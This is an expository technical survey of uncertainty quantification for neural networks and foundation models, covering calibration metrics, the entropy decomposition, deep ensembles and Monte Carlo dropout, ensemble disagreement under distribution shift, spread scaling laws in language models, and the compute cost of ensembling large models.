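# Uncertainty Methods for Foundation Models: Ensembles, Distribution Shift and Unknown Pretraining Data

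## Uncertainty methods and the small classifiers they were built for

Uncertainty quantification in machine learning means attaching to a model's prediction a number that indicates how likely the prediction is to be wrong. People use these numbers to decide when to act on a prediction and when to hand the case over. A clinic, for example, can send doubtful scans to a doctor. Many of the methods in use today date from the second half of the 2010s, and their inventors tested them mostly on neural networks that sort small images into a fixed list of classes. Researchers now apply the same methods and terms to foundation models, which are large models that a developer trains once on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. The terms are still easiest to define for the small classifiers.

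A network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images, sorts photographs into ten classes, which include horses, deer and dogs but not giraffes. It computes ten raw scores and converts them, using a function called softmax, into ten positive numbers that add up to one. Given a photograph of a giraffe, it may assign 0.97 to "horse" or spread the probability over horse, deer and dog. Its training did not favour either response, because the training images included no giraffes. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, warned that people often misread these outputs as the model's confidence, although an input far from all the training data can still receive a probability close to 1. A good uncertainty method would report high uncertainty for the giraffe and low uncertainty for an ordinary horse.

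### Training distribution and distribution shift

The methods assume that every training example, an image x with its label y, is an independent draw from one probability distribution, the training distribution. Nobody sees that distribution directly. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) write it as p\*(x, y) and treat the training set as the only evidence about it. For CIFAR-10, not seeing the distribution matters little, because anyone can download the training images and the test images come from the same source.

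Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. Covariate shift changes the inputs but not the correct answer for each input. For example, a blurred photograph of a frog should still be labelled "frog". Semantic shift introduces classes or meanings absent from the training labels, such as a giraffe shown to a classifier with no giraffe label. Ovadia and colleagues test both, though they don't name semantic shift and refer instead to a completely different dataset.

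Under covariate shift, every image still belongs to one of the classifier's classes, so an experimenter can check whether accuracy falls and whether the classifier's confidence falls with it. With semantic shift, the experimenter can only check whether uncertainty rises, because none of the available classes is correct.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that comes from a distribution other than a given reference distribution. A photograph of a house number is OOD relative to CIFAR-10 but not relative to SVHN, a dataset of such photographs. In work on small classifiers, the reference is nearly always the training distribution, and authors often leave it unstated.

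### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated when its probabilities match frequencies: of the answers it gives with 70% probability, 70% are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1,

where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true one and P̂ the probability that the network attaches to its prediction. No finite test set can settle whether the equation holds exactly, so practitioners estimate the shortfall with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the test predictions into bins by confidence. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and then they average the gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the n predictions:

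ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Suppose 1,000 predictions fall into two bins. The first holds 600 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95, and 510 of them are right, so the accuracy is 0.85 and the gap is 0.10. The second holds 400 with an average confidence of 0.60, and 220 of them are right, so the accuracy is 0.55 and the gap is 0.05. The ECE weights each gap by its bin's share of the predictions, which gives 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

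A useless classifier can have a low ECE. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a network that output 0.1 for every class on every image would have an ECE of zero. Ovadia and colleagues make this point and therefore also report the Brier score, the squared distance between the vector of predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities.

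Guo and colleagues found that neural networks had become more accurate but less well calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, an older five-layer network had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer residual network made fewer mistakes, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. ECE grew with both depth and width. Their explanation is that a network that already classifies almost every training image correctly can still lower its training loss by pushing its probabilities towards 1, and a larger network has more capacity to do so. They do not claim to have shown causation.

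The probability in the definition of calibration is taken over a particular distribution of images and labels, so a network can be well calibrated on sharp photographs and badly calibrated on blurred ones. Guo and colleagues assume that the training, validation and test sets all share one distribution.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A classifier may give "cat" a probability of 0.5 for different reasons. The image may be a 32-pixel smudge that human labellers would themselves split between cat and dog. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains because the outcome varies even for someone who knows the input. Or the training set may have held very few cats of this breed, which is a case of epistemic uncertainty, the part that more data or a better model could remove. The distinction matters in practice because paying for more labels helps with the rare breed but not with the smudge.

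The usual way to separate them is to consult several models in place of one. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, derived the separation for networks whose weights are random variables, and Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, set out the version for a finite ensemble. Call each model in the ensemble a member. Let p₁, …, p_M be the members' probability vectors for one image, and let p̄ be their average. Entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), measures in bits how evenly a vector spreads its probability. It is zero when one class has everything, 1 bit for a fair coin, and about 3.32 bits for an even split over ten classes. The decomposition is then

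H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + I

or, in words, total entropy equals mean member entropy plus mutual information. The mutual information I is the average number of bits by which the entropy drops once one learns which member made the prediction. It is also the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) of the members from their own mean. It is therefore never negative, and it reaches zero only when all the members output the same probabilities. A plainer name for it is disagreement. The customary reading takes the mean member entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement as epistemic.

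If one member of a two-member ensemble predicts 0.9/0.1 over two classes and the other predicts 0.1/0.9, their average is 0.5/0.5 and the total entropy is 1 bit. Each member alone has an entropy of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits, and the remaining 0.531 bits are the disagreement. If both members instead predict 0.5/0.5, the average and the total entropy are the same, but each member alone already has an entropy of 1 bit, so the disagreement is 0. The averaged prediction is therefore not enough to tell the two cases apart.

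If five members each put all their probability for the giraffe on a different class, the total uncertainty is log₂ 5, about 2.32 bits, and all of it is disagreement. If all five split their probability evenly over the ten classes, the total is higher, at 3.32 bits, but none of it is disagreement. If all five assign 0.97 to "horse", the total and the disagreement are both small, so neither would flag the giraffe.

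Depeweg and colleagues tested the decomposition on a problem with a known answer. They drew 750 points from a noisy curve, with many points at the edges and in the middle, few in between, and noise that varied along the curve. Mutual information was correctly high where the points were sparse, while total entropy did not single out those regions. When they used each quantity to choose which points to label next, mutual information led to clearly better models on two of three test problems and about equally good ones on the third.

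Wimmer and colleagues accept that total entropy splits into average entropy and mutual information, but they object to labelling these parts aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a learner has no idea how a coin is biased and treats every probability of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The total entropy is 1 bit, of which about 0.72 bits is average entropy and 0.28 bits is mutual information. If another learner has established that the coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, and considers both equally likely, the mutual information is a full bit. The formula therefore assigns more epistemic uncertainty to the learner who has ruled out nearly everything than to the one who has ruled out nothing. They also object that the average entropy of the ensemble members depends on what the members have learned so far and gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true noise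 in the outcome.

Some experiments support that complaint. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026) trained image networks on growing fractions of CIFAR-10 and related datasets. Disagreement between members mostly fell as the data grew, roughly along a power law, which fits the idea that more data removes epistemic uncertainty. But in various experiments the mean member entropy fell too, and noise in the images themselves should not shrink with more data. Rosso and colleagues still use the measures because they have been useful in practice. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) offers a more principled defence, arguing that mutual information captures how much further data could reduce the uncertainty of a prediction, which is what people mean to ask about when they ask about epistemic uncertainty. It seems fair to treat the decomposition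 as exact for a given set of members, and the names "aleatoric" and "epistemic" as an interpretation that may not fit.

### Where the members come from

In principle, the average should cover every setting of the network's weights that is compatible with the training data, with each setting weighted by its probability. This calculation is infeasible for any network of useful size. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that the decomposition cannot be applied directly because the true data distribution is unknown. Practitioners instead average over a few members, and the best-known ways to obtain them are deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout.

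*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed the more direct approach of training the same network several times.

1. Make M copies of one architecture and give each copy its own random starting weights. They recommend M = 5 as a default.
2. Train every copy separately on the whole training set, in its own random order, with a loss that is a proper scoring rule. The ordinary cross-entropy loss already qualifies.
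3. Run a new image through all M members and average their probability vectors to obtain p̄.
4. Compute the entropy of p̄ for the total and the average of the M separate entropies for the mean member entropy. Subtract to get the disagreement.

The members differ because a neural network's loss has many local minima, and the starting weights and the order of the data determine which one each member reaches. Statisticians who build ensembles from simpler models often train each member on a different random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried this and got worse results, because a standard resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples and deep networks do better with more data. They also proposed optional training on slightly perturbed inputs, which helped on some datasets and made little difference on others.

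In a test much like the giraffe example, they trained ensembles on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and then showed them letters from a matching set called NotMNIST. Entropy on the letters rose as they added members, while entropy on the digits stayed low. The members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. This shows that an unfamiliar class may produce hardly any disagreement if the networks process it much like a familiar one. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, one network misclassified 22.2% of the test images, an average of five misclassified 19.1%, and an average of ten misclassified 18.7%.

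Monte Carlo dropout obtains its members from a single trained network. Dropout is an older training technique that sets randomly chosen units of the network to zero at each training step, which discourages the network from relying too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally switch it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani leave it on and run the same image through the network T times, zeroing a new random set of units each time. This gives T different probability vectors. The arithmetic is then the same as for an ensemble, with T passes in place of M members. The only added computation is the extra passes, and the method works without retraining on any network that already uses dropout. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots and found that ten could give a reasonable estimate. They also proved that a network trained with dropout approximates Bayesian inference in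 a deep Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, which gave the method a theoretical basis.

In their best-known illustration, they rotate a digit 1 step by step through twelve images and make 100 passes through the network for each. The network predicted 1 for the first five images, 5 for the next two and 7 for the last five. On the middle images, the probability of the predicted class varied across almost its whole range from one pass to the next. A single pass could easily have returned "5" with a high probability and no sign that the prediction was unreliable.

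The passes in Monte Carlo dropout share almost all their weights, which seems to limit how much they can differ. In the test with letters, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that the method still gave confident predictions on some letters, and that adding passes raised its entropy much more slowly than adding members raised a deep ensemble's. Other methods draw members from near a single trained solution. The Laplace approximation, for example, fits a bell-shaped distribution around the final weights.

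### The 2019 comparison under shift

By 2019 there were many such methods but, as far as Ovadia and colleagues knew, no large comparison of them under distribution shift. Their study became a standard reference, and is best read as a record of what the field knew about classifiers at the time. They compared a plain network with four other methods: temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by one constant fitted on held-out data; Monte Carlo dropout; deep ensembles of ten networks; and stochastic variational inference, which learns a distribution for each weight. They also included variants of dropout and variational inference that need less computation because they randomise only the last layer.

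The image tests used MNIST digits rotated or moved sideways by growing amounts, and CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures under 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities each. The text test used a small recurrent network trained on ten of the topics in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts, and tested on the other ten topics and on sentences from an unrelated corpus. The paper calls the other ten topics "shifted" data, which is semantic shift by the definitions above. Another test used 37 million records of online advertisements from Criteo, with a growing share of the entries replaced by random tokens. The genomics test used ten known and sixty unknown classes of bacteria.

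Accuracy and calibration both worsened for every method as the corruption grew. On clean or lightly corrupted images, the methods had similarly low ECE. At higher intensities, the ECE of temperature scaling rose steeply, and deep ensembles were the best calibrated. The figures below are for ECE, and each median or upper quartile pools all kinds and intensities of corruption.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
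|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

On CIFAR-10, dropout's median result was slightly better than the ensemble's. The ensemble did better in the harder cases, but even there its ECE of 0.110 means that confidence and accuracy differed by eleven percentage points on average. To test whether the ensemble did better only because it had more parameters, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the plain and dropout networks, and saw no improvement under medium or heavy corruption. Most of the gain from ensembling came with the first five members.

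Ensembles ranked first on most measures, but variational inference did best on MNIST under heavy shift. The team found it hard to get variational inference to work on ImageNet or on the recurrent text network, and they concluded that rankings on MNIST do not carry over to other datasets. On the advertising data, dropout overtook the ensemble in Brier score once random tokens made up more than 60% of the entries, and the ensemble's ECE was middling. Temperature scaling did worse on this data than no correction.

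The results were worse on unfamiliar classes. Most methods gave confident predictions for letters after training on digits. In the text experiment, only the ensembles had consistently higher entropy on the unseen topics. In the genomics experiment, on a mixture of known and unknown bacteria, the best method was right less than 65% of the time even when its confidence was 0.9 or more.

### What the setting took for granted

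Three years later, Wimmer and colleagues described deep ensembles as close to the gold standard of the field, and remarked that the compute needed for training usually keeps M between five and ten. Researchers relied on several conditions that they rarely had to mention, including being able to train ten networks. The table compares these conditions with those for a foundation model. In the table, pretraining means the first and longest training stage, on a very large general corpus, and post-training means later training that shapes behaviour through instruction examples, preferences or reinforcement learning.

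| Assumption | Small classifiers | Foundation models |
|---|---|---|
| Known training set | Researchers work with a fixed dataset that they hold in full, and their test data come from the same source. | The corpus is web-scale, and developers often do not disclose it. |
| Fixed label list | The network chooses among two to a thousand classes, and its probabilities over them add up to one. | A language model writes free text, and many different wordings can express the same answer. |
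| One task | Training and use involve the same task. | One model serves many tasks, including some that nobody specified during training. |
| Cheap retraining | A research group can train five or ten copies from scratch for a single experiment. | Pretraining takes a very large computing budget, and developers usually adapt an existing model in preference to repeating it. |
| One training stage | A single run leads from random weights to the finished classifier. | Pretraining comes first, and one or more stages of post-training follow. |

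## What disagreement between models measures

Disagreement between models captures at best part of their epistemic uncertainty, which is the uncertainty that more data could reduce. If five networks all classify a giraffe as a horse, they hardly disagree, even though a few labelled giraffes would correct them. Anyone using ensembles on foundation models needs to know how large the captured part is, and whether it grows or shrinks as the models get bigger. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) estimates it by comparing losses.

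A language model takes a stretch of text, called the context, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. If it assigns probability q(y) to the token y that does come next, its loss on that token is −log q(y). With natural logarithms, the loss is in units called nats. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.693 nats. Pretraining lowers the average loss over a very large corpus.

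### The visible and the invisible part of the error

Suppose that, after a given context, the next token follows a true distribution p. Ordinary text leaves many continuations open, so even a perfect predictor would have some loss. The expected loss of a model with prediction q is

expected loss = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

where H(p) is the entropy of the true distribution and KL(p ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the prediction from the truth. The entropy is the irreducible loss. The divergence is the reducible loss, the part of the loss that a perfect predictor would not have, and it is zero only if q equals p.

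Now take an ensemble of S members. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mostly combine them with a geometric pool. For each token, they multiply the members' probabilities and take the S-th root. They then divide by Z, the sum of these roots over all tokens, so that the pooled probabilities add up to one. In logarithms,

log q_pool(y) = (1/S) Σₛ log qₛ(y) − log Z.

Reversing the signs turns this into a statement about losses: the pool's loss equals the members' average loss plus log Z. Z is 1 when all the members agree and less than 1 otherwise, so the pool never does worse than the members do on average. The improvement, −log Z, is the spread, which is the average loss of the members minus the loss of their pooled prediction. Subtracting the irreducible loss then gives

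mean reducible loss of the members = spread + reducible loss of the pooled prediction.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the spread the visible part of the members' error and the rest the invisible part. The spread depends only on the predictions, so anyone can compute it before the next token appears. The invisible part depends on p, which nobody knows. It contains the errors the members share, whether from the limited size of the architecture, the shared training data or the training process.

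Suppose the true probability of one token is 0.9 and that of all the others together is 0.1. If both models in a pair give the token 0.6, each has a reducible loss of 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.226 nats. Their pool also gives 0.6, so the spread is 0 and reflects none of this error.

If one member gives 0.5 and the other 0.9, their reducible losses are 0.368 and 0 nats, with a mean of 0.184. The geometric means of their probabilities for the two outcomes are √(0.5 × 0.9) = 0.671 and √(0.5 × 0.1) = 0.224. These sum to Z = 0.894, so the pooled probability is 0.671/0.894 = 0.75. The spread is −ln 0.894 = 0.112 nats, so 61% of the mean reducible loss is visible as disagreement. The remaining 0.072 nats is the pool's own reducible loss.

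The pool's reducible loss cannot be negative, so the members' average error is at least as large as the spread. A large spread therefore means that the average error is large too, but members can have a small spread whether or not they are accurate.

The 61% figure depends on the pooling rule. Averaging the probabilities themselves gives a pooled prediction of 0.7 and a spread of 0.068 nats, or 37% of the error. Mutual information, the disagreement term of the entropy decomposition, is 0.102 nats. It nearly equals the geometric spread when predictions are close together, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found similar trends with all three measures. They prefer the spread because it is part of the loss. They also object to treating the decomposition's other term, mean member entropy, as purely aleatoric, because it includes any epistemic uncertainty that all members share.

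### The role of calibration

The split above is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any set of predictions. Calling the reducible loss epistemic uncertainty requires assuming that the model is calibrated over its entire output. This means that among all the contexts in which it makes exactly the prediction q, the next tokens occur with the frequencies in q.

Suppose a model gives a token 0.6 in many different contexts. In half of them the true probability is 0.9 and in the other half it is 0.3. The average is 0.6, so the model is calibrated, but it fails to tell the two kinds of context apart. Its predictive entropy is 0.673 nats. A predictor that could tell them apart would face an average entropy of only 0.468. The difference, 0.205 nats, is information that the context holds and the model fails to use, and it equals the model's average reducible loss. With X for the context and Y for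 the next token, the general statement is

mean H(q) = H(Y | X) + I(Y; X | q)

in which the last term is the information about the next token that the context still holds once the prediction is known. An ensemble of two such models would show no disagreement, and the customary reading would count all 0.673 nats as aleatoric.

If the true probability were 0.9 in every one of those contexts, the context would hold no further information, but the model would still have a reducible loss of 0.226 nats. This loss is calibration error rather than missing knowledge, because replacing 0.6 with 0.9 wherever it occurs would remove all of it.

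To estimate calibration error, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted corrections that used only a model's own probabilities, then measured how much these lowered the loss on other text. Across 45 public models, the reduction was always less than 0.34% of the original loss. They note that these reductions give only a lower bound on calibration error, since a better correction might lower the loss further. The models were also base models, tested before any post-training, so the result may not extend to chat assistants.

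### Averages that converge

Kirsch describes a way for disagreement to vanish without anyone having learned anything. He takes several ensembles, each of M separately trained networks, and treats each ensemble's averaged prediction as one member of a larger ensemble. The total mutual information then divides into

disagreement between the sub-ensembles + disagreement within them.

As M grows, every sub-ensemble's average approaches the same limit, the average over all the networks the training procedure could produce, so the disagreement between sub-ensembles goes to zero. The individual networks disagree as much as before, but all their disagreement now lies within the sub-ensembles, and comparing the averages does not reveal it. Kirsch calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse.

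He demonstrates it on four noisy points from a sine curve, with ten sub-ensembles of 1 to 64 small networks each. The disagreement shrank as the sub-ensembles grew, even between the points, where there were no data. Random forests, which average many decision trees, behaved the same way, so the effect is not limited to neural networks.

For a test on images, Kirsch used 24 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 (Wide-ResNet-28-1 in his text and appendix, ResNet-50 in a caption). He grouped them into 24 ensembles of one, then 12 of two, and so on up to two of twelve. He then measured how much the ensembles disagreed on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. As the ensembles grew, the disagreement concentrated on smaller and smaller values. It also slowly got worse at separating house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, as measured by AUROC, the chance that a random house number scores higher than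 a random CIFAR-10 image (0.5 is guessing). Some of the fall in disagreement probably comes from the design of the test, because larger ensembles also meant fewer of them. With only two ensembles, the measured disagreement is roughly half what an unlimited number of ensembles of that size would give.

It is hard to dispute that averages converge. Kirsch also hypothesizes that a single wide network already works like an ensemble. Matrix multiplication and pooling layers average over many units, and a wider network averages over more of them. If the hypothesis is right, an ensemble of wide networks is an ensemble of ensembles, and its members would agree more as they got wider.

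In his MNIST experiment, he trained ensembles of ten small networks with two hidden layers and widened both layers by a factor of up to 128. Accuracy on the digits stayed between 98% and 99%. The unfamiliar inputs were pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. The table gives the mean mutual information on each dataset and the AUROC for using it to tell clothing from digits.

| Width | Disagreement on digits | Disagreement on clothing | AUROC |
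|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
| ×8 | 0.018 | 0.162 | 0.842 |
| ×128 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

Disagreement was lower in the wide networks than in the narrow ones, by a factor of four on the digits but only two on the clothing, yet detection improved slightly. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by ten would leave it unchanged. On average, the clothing scored almost six times as high as the digits in the narrow networks and more than eleven times as high in the wide ones. Smaller scores can therefore rank inputs just as well, or better, if they shrink faster on familiar inputs. The absolute gap between the two averages did shrink, from 0.188 to 0.100. A fixed threshold chosen to flag inputs in the narrow networks would miss much of the clothing in the wide ones.

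The improvement in ranking may be specific to MNIST. Kirsch cites Fellaji and Pennerath's *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024), which reports that detection deteriorated significantly for similar ensembles trained on CIFAR-10.

To support the hypothesis, Kirsch extracted ten sub-networks from one MNIST network at 64 times the base width. The procedure learned which rows and columns of the weights to keep, with a reward for choosing differently each time and a penalty for errors on the training set. The sub-networks' disagreement came close to that of ten separately trained networks of the same width, but the reward for different choices may have created some of it. The total entropy of the extracted ensemble was also worse at detecting clothing than the entropy of the intact network. Kirsch accepts that the result is consistent with implicit ensembling but does not establish it as the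 cause of the collapse.

### More data and larger networks in vision

In statistical theory, when the data can determine a model's parameters, epistemic uncertainty falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. Ten times as much data therefore leaves a tenth of the uncertainty. Rosso and colleagues reproduced this rate using a linear approximation of a small network. Full-sized networks have far more parameters than the data can determine, so the theory does not cover them.

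The power-law decline of disagreement in their image experiments held for Monte Carlo dropout, for deep ensembles of five and ten models, and for Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that samples the weights according to their probability given the data. The same kind of law appeared when they trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested on corrupted ones. The exponents varied with the architecture and training settings in ways they could not predict. They conclude that even a lot of data is typically not enough to make epistemic uncertainty negligible.

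Disagreement rose with more data, instead of falling, in one combination they tested: residual networks trained with dropout and sharpness-aware minimisation, which steers training towards flat regions of the loss. They suggest that flat regions may contain a wider variety of functions. Whatever the reason, the rise is unlikely to mean that these networks had more left to learn after seeing more examples.

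Whether disagreement rises with model size depends on the method used to generate the ensemble members. Rosso and colleagues compared four residual networks, from 11.7 million to 60.2 million parameters, all trained on the whole of CIFAR-10. With IVON, a training method that learns a distribution over the weights, disagreement rose with size, as they had expected. With Monte Carlo dropout it stayed flat, which they attributed to the limits of that method. In vision transformers, disagreement under dropout fell slowly with size. They describe the comparison on residual networks as preliminary, and the two methods also used different training schedules. Still, if disagreement depended only on the data and the architecture, it should not rise under one method and stay flat under another, so these trends at least partly reflect how each method generates its members.

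Their experiments with language were smaller. When a GPT-2 model learned modular addition, the measures followed power laws in the amount of data, but only after long training. When they fine-tuned Phi-2, a pretrained language model, the measures stayed flat. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues argue that all these curves describe only the visible part of epistemic uncertainty.

### The spread law in language models

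To measure spread in language models directly, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues needed models that differ in little more than their random seed. They used such models from three open research families: Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi. They added pairs of similar size from two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, and trained a family of very small models that predict text one byte at a time. They compared 72 ensembles of public models and 35 settings of their own. The test text came from an August 2026 web crawl, which lowers the chance that a model had seen it in training. They divided losses by the number of bytes because the families split text into tokens differently. They also multiplied the spread by S/(S − 1) to make ensembles of different sizes comparable.

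The spread followed a shallow power law in the number of parameters N:

spread ≈ c · N^(−γ), with γ between about 0.08 and 0.20.

At these exponents, a model with ten times the parameters has 17% to 37% less spread. At Pythia's exponent of 0.138, halving the spread takes about 150 times as many parameters.

The law seems well supported as a description of a slow decline, but the exact exponents are less certain. Pythia's five ensembles stop at 405 million parameters, and the main analysis excludes seeds with unusually high loss. Including them raises the exponent from 0.138 to 0.169. For DataDecide, adding the two smallest sizes lowers the exponent from 0.162 to 0.128. The largest ensemble of independent seeds has 9.7 billion parameters per member. The study also includes a pair of DeepSeek models with 671 billion parameters each, but they share their early training, which reduces spread.

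Other factors had less influence than size. In the byte-level models, the spread changed little once training had passed 25 bytes of text per parameter. In the image networks of Rosso and colleagues, by contrast, disagreement mostly kept falling with more data, possibly because those networks were trained on one small dataset hundreds of times over, while the byte-level models were continually trained on new text. Longer contexts lowered the spread substantially at first but made little difference beyond about 16 tokens.

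Disagreement may decline so slowly because some tokens are hard to predict. The study sorted tokens into six groups by the entropy of a fixed reference model and followed the same tokens across the Pythia sizes. Disagreement fell quickly with size on easy tokens, such as the end of a common phrase. It fell slowly on hard tokens, which made up a growing share of the total disagreement. It is still not known why this total should follow a power law.

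At this scale, models still disagreed more on text unlike ordinary web pages than on web text. The team tested folk tunes in a letter notation, chemical formulas written as strings, records of chess games, and formal proofs in the language Lean. The spread was in some cases several times higher than on web text, and it still fell roughly as a power law, with a different level and slope for each domain. The team does not assume that this material was absent from pretraining, so the experiment tests specialised text, which may not be unseen. A higher spread also doesn't show that disagreement reveals a larger share of the error, because the total error may be higher too.

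### A shrinking signal and a growing share

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also conclude that ensembles of larger models capture a growing share of the error, even though the spread falls with size. Both can be true if the invisible part of the error falls faster than the spread. In all six series to which they fitted separate laws, the invisible part did fall faster, with exponents from 0.17 to 0.33 that were each larger than the spread's exponent in the same series.

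With an assumed irreducible loss of 0.334 nats per byte, the mean reducible loss of Pythia ensemble members fell 56%, from 0.581 at 14 million parameters to 0.254 at 405 million. The spread fell only 37%, from 0.047 to 0.030, so the visible share rose from 8.1% to 11.7%. The table gives the smallest and largest ensemble in each family with independent seeds, under the same assumption.

| Family | Parameters per member | Spread, nats per byte | Visible share |
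|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million to 405 million | 0.047 to 0.030 | 8.1% to 11.7% |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 7 million to 1.3 billion | 0.038 to 0.021 | 5.3% to 11.8% |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 190 million to 1.3 billion | 0.027 to 0.020 | 9.5% to 11.6% |
| Delphi | 447 million to 9.7 billion | 0.031 to 0.016 | 9.3% to 14.4% |

Even in the largest Delphi models, about 86% of the average error produces no disagreement between seeds.

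In Kirsch's collapse, enlarging the sub-ensembles drives the disagreement between them to zero but leaves the errors common to all the networks unchanged, so the visible share also goes to zero. Enlarging a language model also removes some of the common errors, and in these measurements it removed them faster than it removed the disagreement. Whether the visible share rises or falls therefore depends on what happens to the common errors, and cannot be determined from a curve of disagreement alone.

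The weak point is that the visible share, unlike the measured spread, depends on the irreducible loss, which nobody can measure directly. The estimate used, 0.317 nats per byte, is the value that made the power laws fit best, with a plausible range from 0.260 to 0.334. The upper end is the lowest loss that any model in the study achieved on the test text, since the irreducible loss cannot be higher than that. If the irreducible loss were zero, the visible share would fall with model size in the public families. The share starts to grow with size instead once the irreducible loss passes a value between 0.14 and 0.20, depending on the family. These values are all below the plausible range, so the share probably does grow. But the range assumes that the losses follow power laws, and the rate of growth is very uncertain. Extrapolated to a trillion parameters, the central estimates of the share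 run from 13% to 33%, and uncertainty about the irreducible loss widens this to between 10% and 42%.

It is also somewhat uncertain which quantity follows a power law. If the total reducible loss and the spread each follow one, and the spread falls more slowly, the spread would eventually exceed the total, which is impossible. If the visible and invisible parts of the loss each follow one instead, the spread's share of the total stays below 100%. Both descriptions fit the existing models about equally well, and only larger model families could distinguish between them.

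Another check avoids the irreducible loss by using a stronger model as a stand-in for the truth, for example MPT-30B for the Pythia models. The visible share again rose overall with size in all five families tested. But the stand-in makes errors too, and these matter more as the smaller models approach its quality, so the team left out the largest DataDecide size.

The stand-in also made it possible to test whether spread predicts which contexts a model handles badly. At the largest size in each public family, spread accounted for 27% to 54% of the variation in error across contexts, while the entropy of a single model accounted for 10% to 27%. In the byte-level models, entropy predicted error better than spread at every size. Some of spread's advantage is built in, because the error here is the average error of the members, and spread is one of its two components.

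A large visible share is not always a good sign. In another experiment, the team trained one of two small byte-level models with a reward for differing from the other. The spread more than doubled, but the members' average loss rose by 93% to 106% of the added spread, so the pooled prediction barely changed. The reward had caused nearly all of the newly visible error.

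## What it costs to ensemble a large model

A developer who built a deep ensemble of foundation models would pay for pretraining five or ten times. The same budget could train one much larger model, so the fair comparison for an ensemble is with that model rather than with one of its own members.

### Training, memory and serving

The usual estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

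training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more when the training algorithm works out how to change it. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens needs about 5.9 × 10²³ operations, and five such models need 2.9 × 10²⁴.

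This model has 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute under the Chinchilla scaling rule. The rule increases parameters and data in proportion, so training compute grows with the square of the model's size. Five times the compute is therefore enough to train a model √5 ≈ 2.24 times as large on 2.24 times as much data, or 157 billion parameters on 3.13 trillion tokens. A developer with no more text could instead use that compute to train one model with 350 billion parameters on the original 1.4 trillion tokens.

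| Option | Training tokens | Training operations | Weights at 2 bytes per parameter | Operations per token served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 70-billion model | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 140 GB | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| Five 70-billion models | the same 1.4 trillion for each | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 700 GB | 7.0 × 10¹¹ |
| One 157-billion model | 3.13 trillion | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 313 GB | 3.1 × 10¹¹ |
| One 350-billion model | 1.4 trillion | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 700 GB | 7.0 × 10¹¹ |

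Storing the ensemble's weights is a small problem, since anyone who can train these models can afford 700 GB of disk space. Running the ensemble is harder, because the weights must be held in the processors' memory, which is much scarcer, and each member also keeps its own cache of intermediate results for the text it is working on. Training doesn't require all the members to be in memory at once, because the developer can train them one after another.

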